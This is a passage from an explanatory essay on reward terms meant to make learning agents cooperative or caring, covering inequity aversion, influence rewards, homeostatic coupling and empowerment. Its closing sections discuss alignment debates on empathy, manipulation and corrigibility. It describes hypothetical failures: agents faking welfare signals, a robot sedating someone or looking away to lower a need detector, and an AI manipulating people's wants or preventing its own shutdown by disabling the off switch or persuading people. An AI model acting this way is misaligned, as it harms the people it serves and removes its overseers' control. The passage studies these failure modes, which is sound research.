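which means $p$ must be at least 0.75. A player with $\alpha = 0.5$ also counts what happens to its partner. Hunting alone is now worth $(-2+1)/2 = -0.5$, and so is foraging while the partner hunts alone, because the partner gets gored. The condition becomes

$$2p - 0.5(1-p) \ge -0.5p + (1-p)$$

and the threshold falls to 0.375. Many pairs that would have drifted into foraging should now end up hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows with either player's $\alpha$, and that a high enough $\alpha$ in just one of them is sufficient. In simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent did almost as much good as two.

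The result weakened in larger groups. Making one agent prosocial helped a lot when it was the central agent, playing with four others who weren't linked to each other, but had little effect when all five played with one another. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on the player who made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

A social term can make an outcome worth more, but agents also have to reach that outcome through exploration before they can learn to seek it. In a grid world where the stag chases the nearest agent, making one agent prosocial helped little, because two agents moving at random rarely step on the stag together, and the one being chased learns to run away. In another game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it ripened, when picking it gave each player 2 points. Making one agent prosocial helped there, because agents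 moving at random often came across ripe plants.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took a different term from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person prefers to divide outcomes between themselves and others. They express the division as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

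Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. If an agent has 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. Equal rewards give 45°, and if only the others have anything it is 90°. Each agent has a target angle, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$, and loses reward for missing it:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\big|$$

The angle depends only on proportions. An agent with a target of 45° is as close to its target when everyone has 1 apple as when everyone has 100, so only its own reward $r_i$ pushes it toward the larger harvest.

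McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, and drew five agents for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives average group returns, along with equality scores on which 1 means that everyone earned the same:

| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
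|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All equal-sharing (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that aimed for equal shares got almost nothing in Cleanup, probably because a group in which nobody eats is already equal. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, since McKee and colleagues chose $w$ by testing altruistic agents.

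Five altruistic agents can't all leave everything to the others, so these populations split into two roles. Most agents worked for the rest, and a few ate the apples. A designer who looked only at the total for HarvestPatch would have picked this population as the best. Mixed populations had higher median returns in both worlds, and those with a high average target mostly avoided this split. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) notes that researchers had hardly explored how diverse preferences help agents deal with unfamiliar partners.

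McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each world. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, so they didn't strip the same patch together. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while they could still see apples. The reward had no term for any of these habits. They resemble conventions, but they aren't norm-following, since the agents don't keep to them to meet a group requirement.

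### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

People often reject an unfair division even when rejecting it costs them money. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this, inequity aversion, in which a person dislikes having less than others and also, usually to a smaller extent, dislikes having more. For $N$ players:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

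The parameter $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one in the stag hunt) sets the penalty for being behind, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for being ahead. Suppose three players receive 6, 2 and 1, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The middle player is 4 behind the first and 1 ahead of the last, so its utility is

$$2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(4) - \tfrac{0.5}{2}(1) = 2 - 2 - 0.25 = -0.25$$

The top player's utility is 3.75 and the bottom player's is −2. If the middle player pays 1 coin to destroy 3 of the top player's coins, the payoffs become 3, 1 and 1, and the middle player's utility rises to $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 0$. The penalty for being behind can therefore motivate punishment, even though the total drops from 9 coins to 5.

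Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula for reinforcement learning. Agents seldom eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would register an inequality every time one of them ate an apple. The researchers instead compared running totals of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total. In a search over parameter values, they got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

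They tested the two penalties separately, comparing each with a baseline of agents rewarded only for their own apples and trained with A3C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. They loosely call the penalty for being ahead guilt and the penalty for being behind envy. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty did well, and two of the five regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste, while the envy penalty didn't help. In Harvest, the guilt penalty brought only a small improvement and the envy penalty a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had it.

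The difference comes from what an agent can do about each penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that grows apples for them to eat, and it soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can fine whoever is ahead, but this gives neither of them more reason to clean. In Harvest, cooperating means not eating at the wrong moment. Whether that reduces guilt depends on the layout of the apples, which keeps changing, so guilt is a noisy learning signal. Envy works because an agent that eats too fast pulls ahead, and an envious neighbour then fines it at about the time it is overeating, so it learns to slow down.

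Hughes and colleagues supported this explanation by delaying the penalties, which removed their benefit. Both terms seem to work largely by turning a distant harm to the group into an immediate loss for an individual, which avoids the delay that makes these worlds so hard to learn.

Guilt and envy also produced different behavior in small two-player tests modelled on laboratory games. Selfish agents never pressed a button that changed the other player's supply. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples. Envious agents pressed one that removed apples from a richer player, although they gained none themselves. In Harvest, the fines used up a large share of what the group collected. Although these fines resemble norm enforcement, they have no rule behind them, unlike in simulations where agents learn norms from sanctions. An envious agent fines whoever is ahead, including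 someone who got there by harvesting carefully.

### A reward for influencing others

The terms so far all depend on what other agents receive. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried rewarding an agent for changing what others do, whether or not the change benefits those others.

To measure the influence of agent $k$ on agent $j$, the method takes the probabilities of $j$'s possible actions given what $k$ did. It then imagines the other actions that $k$ could have taken and averages $j$'s responses over them, which gives $j$'s behavior if it took no account of $k$. The influence reward is the divergence between these two distributions, added up over the other agents:

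$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

Here $a_k$ and $a_j$ are the agents' actions, $s_j$ is what $j$ sees, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose $k$ moves left half the time and stays still otherwise, and $j$ goes left with probability 0.9 if $k$ does and 0.1 if $k$ stays. On average $j$ goes left half the time, so when $k$ moves left the influence is

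$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

If $j$ ignored $k$, it would be zero. The agent's full reward is a weighted sum of $c_k$ and its own apples.

Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest. In the first, only some agents earned the influence reward, and the calculation had direct access to the other agents' policies. In the second, agents could send one another symbols with no built-in meaning, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learned its own model of how the others behave and used it to estimate its influence. The final group rewards, from the best settings they found, were:

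| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat selfish learning in both worlds. But no version beat inequity aversion in both, so the claim that influence surpassed the earlier record depends on choosing a different version for each world. Controls without the influence reward generally did worse than the matching influence agents, even though they could see others' actions, send messages or learn to predict others.

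Agents rewarded for influence cooperated better even though they had no concern for one another. Jaques and colleagues found part of the reason by watching recordings. In one Cleanup group, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Agents with a different view could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples nearby, and they changed their plans. The influencing agent had no stake in informing them. But the other agents, each trying to get apples, will change their behavior in response to a signal only if doing so tends to get them more apples, so an agent rewarded for influence benefits from being informative.

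The messages give cleaner evidence for this. The listeners earned nothing for listening and were free to ignore any symbol. Across 100 training runs and settings, agents that were influenced more also earned more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting gave apples no weight when training the choice of symbol. Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a liar. Agents that meet only once have less reason to be honest.

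Jaques and colleagues also built a small world in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either let it out or eat apples, which never run out. After training, a selfish agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, because a freed agent can respond to it in many more ways. This result depends on the only available influence being helpful. If the agent had been able to lock a free agent in the box, that would also have changed the other's behavior, and the reward formula has no term to penalize it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative, and they describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. A designer who wants compassion should be wary of substituting a drive for power over others, even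 though it worked in these worlds.

Group scores can also be misleading. Jaques and colleagues, like earlier researchers, discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a group scores very high when one fewer agent is collecting them. They also trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. These agents raised the group's total reward, but it was divided very unequally. In Cleanup, every setting that scored more than 20 points for the group left at least one agent with a return of zero or less.

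### Evolving the social terms

Researchers chose the terms above by hand, but Wang and colleagues evolved theirs, in a social version of Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function. Each agent's reward was its own apples plus the output of a neural network that took the five agents' recent rewards as input. With two hidden units, such a network has only 14 parameters. The agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning within their lifetimes, while mutation and selection slowly changed the networks.

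In one arrangement, each of 50 agents had its own reward network, agents met at random, and selection favored those that collected the most for themselves. In Cleanup, this did no better than having no social term, and it did only moderately better in Harvest. When an agent's reward makes it clean the river, it feeds its rivals, so selection removes that reward.

Either of two changes to the arrangement solved both dilemmas. In the first, Wang and colleagues grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so cooperators mostly met other cooperators. In the second, agents still met at random, but all five in an episode used the same reward network, and selection was based on the group's total. Both changes worked about as well as inequity aversion. Grouping cooperators together had no effect without the reward networks, which shows that the social inputs to the reward contributed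 to this success.

The evolved networks also differed between the worlds. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units ended up with almost no weight, and Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining reward as simply making agents like it when others are rewarded. In Harvest, both units kept large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because the agents also had to respond to others taking too much. This fits what Hughes and colleagues found with hand-designed rewards.

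The failed arrangement may be the most informative one for the comparison with human drives, because it shows that a benefit to the group wasn't enough for selection to produce a concern for others. Selection did produce one when cooperators met each other or when the designers scored each reward network on the group's total. An engineer is free to do the same. As an account of how evolution gave humans social drives, group scoring models one possible route, and biologists dispute this kind of explanation because it relies on selection between groups.

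### Selfish partners and hidden rewards

Most of these experiments gave every agent the same kind of reward. In the coin game, an agent that weights the other player's payoff as heavily as its own always pays. Against a selfish player, it would lose 200 coins over 100 rounds while the selfish player gained 300. More training wouldn't help, because the agent already scores well on its own reward function.

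Inequity aversion offers some protection. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives one player the following utilities in the coin game:

| | Other pays | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1 | −7 |
| Keeps | 0.5 | 0 |

This player prefers to pay if the other pays and to keep its coins if the other doesn't. The two penalties have turned the social dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation depends on trust. The player should pay only if it is at least 93% sure that the other will. An agent like this is hard to exploit, but two of them could easily end up never paying.

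Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because guilt solved Cleanup only when nearly every agent had it. A single envious agent could police a group in Harvest, but it took many fines. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that if the partner can't adapt, the agent would do better to be selfish. They suggest cooperating only with partners who cooperate. A designer could write that condition into a reward with a little memory, like the turn-taking machine, but the reward would need a way to detect who is cooperating.

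Most of these reward terms rely on information that people don't have. Social value orientation, inequity aversion and the evolved networks all take other agents' rewards directly from the simulator, as payoff weighting does. Wang and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of those rewards, and suggest replacing it with something an agent could observe, such as a smile or a frown. Agents could then learn to fake the signal. The influence reward doesn't need other agents' rewards because it uses only actions, though in its most realistic version each agent has to learn to predict what every other agent will do.

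The parameters also need tuning for each world. McKee and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in HarvestPatch. For the version of the influence reward that uses a learned model, Jaques and colleagues used a weight of 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. With plain payoff weighting, the same weight of 0.85 on the others' rewards gave the highest total in both worlds, but those were the very unequal groups. If a designer must run a large search to reset a formula's two parameters in each new world, that search is part of what the designer supplies, even though the formula is short.

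### Results from 2025 and 2026

Testing these terms used to require a great deal of computing. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Cleanup, Harvest and several other dilemmas to run on graphics processors, where training is at least 50 times faster than on Melting Pot, the earlier standard suite. They confirmed that their versions of the games are social dilemmas. Their methods include social value orientation and a method related to payoff weighting, in which each agent keeps a share of its reward and divides the rest among the others, but not the influence reward.

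Inequity aversion has held up less well over long training. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares it in Harvest with a reward that combines altruism and fairness. The inequity-averse agents improved quickly but then got worse, settling well below their peak. Agents with the combined reward learned more slowly but kept improving, and finished near that peak level. Inequity aversion would have looked better if training had stopped early, so early success with a social term is weak evidence that cooperation will last.

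Fairness terms also go wrong when agents aren't equals. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Fairness over Equality* with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays the other, who stays loyal, the betrayer serves 5 years and the loyal prisoner serves 3. Inequity aversion then penalises the loyal prisoner for being better off. In the paper's asymmetric versions of the standard worlds, inequity aversion and social value orientation both performed poorly because the rewards treated natural differences between agents as signs of selfishness. An agent that could never earn much might even defect to close the gap.

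Their remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing within its own range, from its lowest running total so far to its highest. They also hold agents with more impact on the world to a higher standard. With these changes, cooperation emerged faster than with the existing methods. In a third change, they replaced the view of everyone's rewards with local feedback, and performance stayed about the same, which is encouraging for the problem of hidden rewards. But because scores are adjusted for range, an agent that has always had very little gets the top score whenever it has slightly more than usual, so this measure of fairness could rate lasting deprivation as satisfactory.

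*OpenSocialJax* (2026) places current frontier models in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where each agent sees and pursues only its own reward. The models showed some promise, but none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent said it planned to rely on the others to clean while it concentrated on harvesting. The agents had no social reward term, so the experiment doesn't test whether one would have helped, but it does suggest that greater general ability doesn't make up for the lack of one.

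## Rewards for meeting another's needs or keeping their options open

Payoff weighting requires knowing what other agents are trying to get. That is easy in Cleanup and Harvest, where everyone wants apples, but people's goals are much harder to specify. Two other short reward terms don't require knowing those goals. One rewards an agent when another's hunger or other bodily need decreases, since people need food whatever else they want. The other rewards the agent for widening the range of things another person could do next.

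### Hunger as a distance

Living things keep variables such as energy and temperature close to a set point, a process called homeostasis. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory that Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, an agent's drive $D$ is the distance of its bodily variables from their set points, and reward is the fall in that distance. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write it as

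$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Food therefore rewards a hungry agent and does nothing, or worse, for a full one. The agent also can't profit by starving itself in order to enjoy a meal, because a rise in drive costs as much as the later fall pays back. (This is the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping.)

Now suppose the reward counts a partner's drive as well. The set point is 10 units of energy, the agent has 8, its partner has 2, and drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the agent gives away 3 units, both end up with 5. The agent's drive rises from $2^2 = 4$ to $5^2 = 25$, a loss of 21. The partner's falls from $8^2 = 64$ to 25, a gain of 39. With a weight $w$ on the partner's drive, sharing pays if

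$$39w > 21$$

so $w$ must be above about 0.54. If drive were the plain distance, the agent would lose 3, the partner would gain 3, and sharing would need a weight above 1. Squaring makes each unit of food worth most to whoever is hungriest.

The weight also determines how much the agent gives if it can hand over one unit at a time:

| Unit given | Agent's drive rises by | Partner's drive falls by | Weight needed |
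|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Second | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| Third | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Fourth | 11 | 9 | 1.22 |

An agent that gives the other's drive a weight of 0.5 gives one unit and stops, while one that weights both drives equally gives three units, which leaves the two drives level. An agent that weights the other player's payoff in the coin game has no such stopping point, because 3 coins count the same however many the other player already has.

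Yoshida and Man's coupling has the same form, $D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$, with $w = 0.5$. But their agents hand over food they haven't eaten, so giving means forgoing a meal rather than losing energy they already have. Energy also drains over time, so they face the choice repeatedly. In their simplest world, energy has only two levels, so drive isn't a squared distance. The threshold of 0.54 applies only to the toy case.

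### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built a minimal version of this. One agent, the Possessor, has food and on every step either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is High or Low. High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step and stays Low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low.

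A Possessor that cares only about itself should always eat, because passing carries a small risk of going hungry. For a Possessor that is High, passing instead of eating brings a one-in-ten chance of adding 2.9 to its drive, an expected increase of about 0.29. Feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.9, which counts as a reduction of about 1.5 for a Possessor that gives the Partner's drive a weight of 0.5. On this one-step view, any weight above roughly 0.1 would make passing the better choice, so the experiment's weight of 0.5 was well above the minimum.

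Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions: with only its own drive, with the ability to see the Partner's energy as well, with coupling to the Partner's drive, and with both. Only coupled Possessors kept themselves and the Partner alive for long. Seeing the Partner's energy made no difference without coupling, but it helped coupled Possessors time their help better. Those that couldn't see it passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could passed food mainly when the Partner was Low.

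The same pattern appeared in two harder worlds. In one, the Partner sits at the left end of a row of five squares and food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. In the other, both agents roam a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other to bring it food, and random accidents sometimes put a healthy agent in that condition. Selfish agents would do better if they rescued each other, since either could have an accident. They didn't learn to, presumably because each rescue leaves the rescuer worse off and rewards only the agent being rescued.

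The failure of the agents that could only see is limited evidence about observation, because nothing in their reward gave them a use for what they saw. In the food-sharing world, eating was their best action whatever the Partner's state, so training worked as it should. Sanyal (2026) acknowledges this limit in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, a small replication with a hand-built controller that plans but doesn't learn. With the coupling weight at zero, information about the partner can't affect the score the controller uses to choose actions, so the result doesn't show that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system.

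Yoshida and Man ended the episode for both agents if either one died. This might have given the Possessor a hidden incentive to keep its Partner alive, although the uncoupled agents ignored it. Sanyal removed that incentive, and coupled agents still helped. They stopped helping when he cut the coupling but left the rest of the controller intact, and also when he fed the coupling the wrong partner's energy.

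In Sanyal's one-step world, with the agent's energy at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20, the agent switches from eating the food to passing it only when the weight on its partner's distress reaches about 0.91. This threshold is probably so close to 1 partly because he measures distress as the plain shortfall from the set point, so a unit of food counts the same however hungry the partner is. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch and carry the food, a weight of 0.25 was enough as long as energy drained slowly. When it drained faster and food restored less, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue within the 18 steps available. A designer who tuned the weight only in the easier corridor would not have seen this failure.

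### Reading need from outward signs

So far the reward function has received the Partner's energy directly from the simulator, as it received payoffs in Cleanup. In their 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man tried to have the Possessor estimate that energy instead. Each agent's energy produces an "expression", a list of five numbers that anyone can see. The function that turns energy into expressions is fixed and identical in both agents. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to infer energy from expressions. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the estimate in its reward.

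In the row of five squares, groups survived for the following average numbers of steps. Where there are two figures, the Possessor received the Partner's expression either raw or already decoded:

| Decoder | Sees the Partner only | Coupled only | Sees and coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 356 / 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 / 2,812 |
| Untrained | 368 / 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 / 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats dies after about 333 steps, since it loses 0.003 per step and the limit is −1. The agents in the first column lasted about that long, so they were probably feeding the Partner almost nothing.

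Surprisingly, a decoder with random weights (bottom row), which was never trained to read expressions, still extended the Partner's life in this world, though not in the food-sharing one. Yoshida and Man leave the reason open. A random decoder's output may still vary with the Partner's energy and, in some runs, happen to fall when the Partner eats. The results varied a lot between runs, which fits that guess.

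The method solves part of the hidden-reward problem, but it relies on the two agents having identical bodies and expressions. A robot doesn't feel hunger or show a low battery in its face, so it couldn't learn to read people by studying itself. It would need some other detector, and the coupling would then reward whatever lowered the detector's reading. In these simulations, the only way to do that was to feed the Partner. A robot in a home could instead give someone a sedative. It could also look away from a hungry person, which would earn as much as feeding them if the detector counts an unseen person as having no needs.

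### Whether care comes free

In coupling, the designer adds a term for the partner's welfare, but some researchers think a learning agent might come to care about others without one. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Beren Millidge, 2023) argues for this. The brain has few basic rewards and an enormous number of possible situations, so it has to learn a model that predicts reward from its internal representation of a situation. A good world model represents "I am eating chocolate" and "my friend is eating chocolate" in similar ways, because much of what is true of one is true of the other. A reward model that generalises smoothly will then predict some reward for the friend's chocolate too, so an agent whose reward function is purely selfish can end up valuing good things that happen to others. On this view, empathy arises from learning, and evolution only had to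 extend it in some cases and suppress it in others, such as toward rivals.

Steven Byrnes calls this obviously flawed in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, and both are food that one can pick up with a fork, but nobody who has tasted both likes feta because they like tofu. Eating tofu differs even more from watching a friend eat it, since only eating involves chewing, tasting or feeling full. A world model that makes good predictions has to represent these differences, and the reward model can then use them.

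Ordinary learning makes the correction. Suppose the reward model predicts a reward of 1 when Ahmed eats. No reward arrives, so the error is −1 and the prediction drops. If each observation removes a tenth of the error, the prediction falls to about 0.12 after 20 observations. Eating tofu oneself still brings a reward, so the prediction for that stays high. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't think the effect would last even five minutes.

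In the discussion under his own post, Millidge concedes that strong optimisation will probably eliminate the spillover effect, and he observes that people do lose some empathy with age and repeated exposure. Byrnes suspects that they have often learned to direct their attention elsewhere. To explain why so much empathy survives in adults, Millidge suggests that another brain region may check whether the signal concerns a friend or an enemy and then supply real reward or punishment. But that would be an added term in the reward function, which is what Byrnes says is needed. They still disagree about how much of the mechanism evolution had to build, but they are close to agreeing that spillover alone won't keep an agent kind, which is the point that matters to a designer.

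Other versions of the argument put the overlap elsewhere. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes that humans built their models of themselves from circuits that had evolved to model other apes, so another's emotion and one's own are written to "the same memory address". This would explain why modelling someone's pain hurts. The proposal has trouble explaining cases where modelling someone's feelings produces the opposite feeling. For example, a commenter on Byrnes's post describes winning a strategy game at the last minute and chuckling at his opponent's imagined dismay, even though he simulates it perfectly well.

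A reader of the same post proposes that the right environment might be enough. The welfare of those around a young social animal predicts its own, because contented adults are more likely to feed it. A selfish learner would then have a reason to value their welfare, and further experience wouldn't correct this. Byrnes replies that people readily drop what they learned in childhood once circumstances change. For years, driving a car would have been dangerous and illegal for him, but he started driving when he was old enough. Care that rests on dependence should likewise disappear when a child becomes independent, and an AI could lose it when it no longer needs people.

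Yoshida and Man's agents provide a modest test of whether shared representations reliably turn into care. The Possessor that received decoded expressions read its Partner through a network trained on its own states, which all but guaranteed that it represented itself and its Partner in the same way. If shared representations reliably led to care, that agent should have helped at least a little, but groups with it lasted only 342 steps. This is only slight evidence against Millidge, because the agent's network was tiny and had nothing resembling the rich world model he has in mind.

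Developers can also create overlap deliberately. Marc Carauleanu, whom Byrnes mentions as making similar claims to Millidge's, has worked on self-other overlap training for language models. It fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity on a text about itself moves closer to its activity on a matching text about someone else. The hope is that a model that represents the two alike will be less inclined to deceive. Byrnes's objection applies differently here because the training penalises the model for telling self and other apart, which works against the unlearning. This pressure ends when that part of the training ends. Later training for another purpose could restore the distinction wherever it is useful, and an assistant constantly needs it, for example to keep track of whose password or medicine it is dealing with.

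It is also unclear whether overlap would favour kindness. A commenter on Millidge's post points out that if another person's liking for chocolate influences an agent's values, the agent will most likely learn "it's good for me to eat chocolate", which leads to competition for the chocolate.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), shares Millidge's intuition but builds concern for others into the agent instead of hoping it will emerge on its own. The agent doesn't know the other agents' rewards, so it imagines itself in another agent's position, estimates what that position would be worth by its own standards, and adds the result to its ordinary value estimate. Because this concern is part of the design, learning can't remove it as a mistake. The method works best for things that are bad for nearly everyone, such as physical harm. Like the golden rule,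 it has trouble when others want something different from what the agent would want in their place.

### Counting another person's options

A helper that can't tell what someone wants can still open doors for them. The formal version uses empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about the state it will be in afterwards:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is an action or a short sequence of actions, $S'$ is the resulting state, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Someone in a locked room who can reach 4 places has 2 bits of empowerment. If unlocking the door lets them reach 16, they have 4 bits.

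Outcomes that vary only by chance don't add to an agent's empowerment. A sailor on a raft in a storm could end up in many places, but if paddling doesn't affect which one, the sailor's empowerment is zero.

Researchers first used empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, as an intrinsic reward for the agent itself. Later work rewarded one agent for the empowerment of another, so that it would learn to help. In 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded agents for increasing the number of states that another agent could reach. In several small simulated worlds, the agents learned to help without knowing the other agent's goal, and did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate. An earlier method, called assistance via empowerment, used a similar signal to help people in a simulated piloting task without inferring where they were trying to go.

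A reward for keeping another agent's options open also penalizes locking that agent up, which Jaques and colleagues' influence reward did not do.

Jacob Cannell's 2022 post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes a much more ambitious proposal, which is to build AI that increases humanity's control over the future. Such control is useful for nearly any long-term goal, so agents with very different goals should all seek it. An AI that increased humanity's control would therefore serve most of what people want in the long run, even if nobody could specify it. In a reply to Byrnes, Cannell says that ordinary empowerment, in which an agent seeks control for itself, "just results in sociopathic dangerous AGI" if used alone.

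Rewarding a helper for increasing a person's empowerment is attractive as a compact reward because the formula fits on one line. One problem is that the formula leaves important choices to the designer. The designer must choose the state description, which determines which outcomes count as different. If it distinguishes toothpaste brands, a helper can raise a person's empowerment by stocking the bathroom with several of them. The designer must also choose how far ahead to look, and empowerment over long horizons in a complicated world is so hard to estimate that any real system would use a rough approximation.

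People also choose to give up options. A woman who wants to marry, have children and move to a remote island will be able to reach fewer states afterwards, and a helper that maximised her options would try to talk her out of it. In a group, giving one person more options often leaves another with fewer. The formula has no rule for combining different people's options, so the designer would need to supply that too. This reward also gives a helper no reason to help a man who has plenty of options but is miserable, though a reward coupled to his distress might.

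### Wants that an AI can change

The empowerment formula takes a maximum over everything a person could choose to do, so it doesn't depend on what they would choose. An AI could persuade someone to want something entirely different without changing their empowerment. This is harmless in a grid world, where the agent being helped can't be persuaded, but it may be the most serious objection to using empowerment as a reward for a capable AI that talks with people.

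Byrnes considers empowerment in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) because he wants a firm safeguard against a problem with his Sympathy Reward. This reward makes others' pleasure rewarding, and on its own it could produce an AI that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin. A reward for keeping people's options open would at least penalize strapping them down, but an AI that wanted people on heroin could also change what they want, gradually and with their agreement.

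Preventing this requires distinguishing good counsel from manipulation, and Byrnes doubts that a precise distinction exists. In his account, people ordinarily consider a choice someone's own if it traces back to that person's free will, which they picture as having no earlier cause. A choice is manipulated if it traces back to someone else's will. But every desire has earlier causes, and the better an observer can predict a person, the less sense this picture makes. A very capable AI might see people the way an engineer sees a pile of rocks, as a system that responds to pushes. The idea of leaving them free to decide would then have little influence on its plans. Humans who become good at changing minds tend to keep the idea but not apply it to their own behavior, which they call "inspiration" or "leadership".

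The same difficulty affects corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI or shut it down. Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI's only overriding goal. The AI would aim to empower a designated group of people to guide, correct and control it, and would protect itself only as far as needed to keep them in control. This goal is narrower than widening everyone's options, and it directly addresses shutdown. But an AI can prevent shutdown by disabling the off switch or by convincing people not to press it, so the goal must still specify which kinds of persuasion are allowed.

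As a stopgap, Max Harms has suggested penalising the AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been had it done nothing. He admits that this also discourages harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms answered that telling someone the shop is shut changes their plan but not their values, whereas harrowing stories about pigs might change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the point, but he has no idea how to give a brain-like AGI a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction.

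Some replies to Byrnes are persuasive, since a concept can be useful without being exact. One commenter defines deception without mentioning free will: A tells B falsehoods or half-truths, B comes to believe something false, and B acts on that belief in a way that serves A. This definition covers many of the worst cases, but an AI could still steer people without giving them any false beliefs, by carefully choosing which truths to tell them. Another commenter argues that any general intelligence has to break problems into parts, and that the processes working on the parts mustn't overwrite one another's goals. If so, every such system already has some way to avoid manipulation, and there may be a natural concept of it, though we can't tell from the argument what that concept is.

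In his reply, Cannell concedes the main point, that empowering people does not rule out manipulating them. He writes that an AI that maximised human empowerment might find manipulation the best way to secure people's long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment will face this trade-off, and compares it to the one parents face. The comparison is less reassuring than he may intend, because children usually grow up and become able to overrule their parents, which people might not be able to do with an AI.

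## A proposed brain circuit behind human compassion

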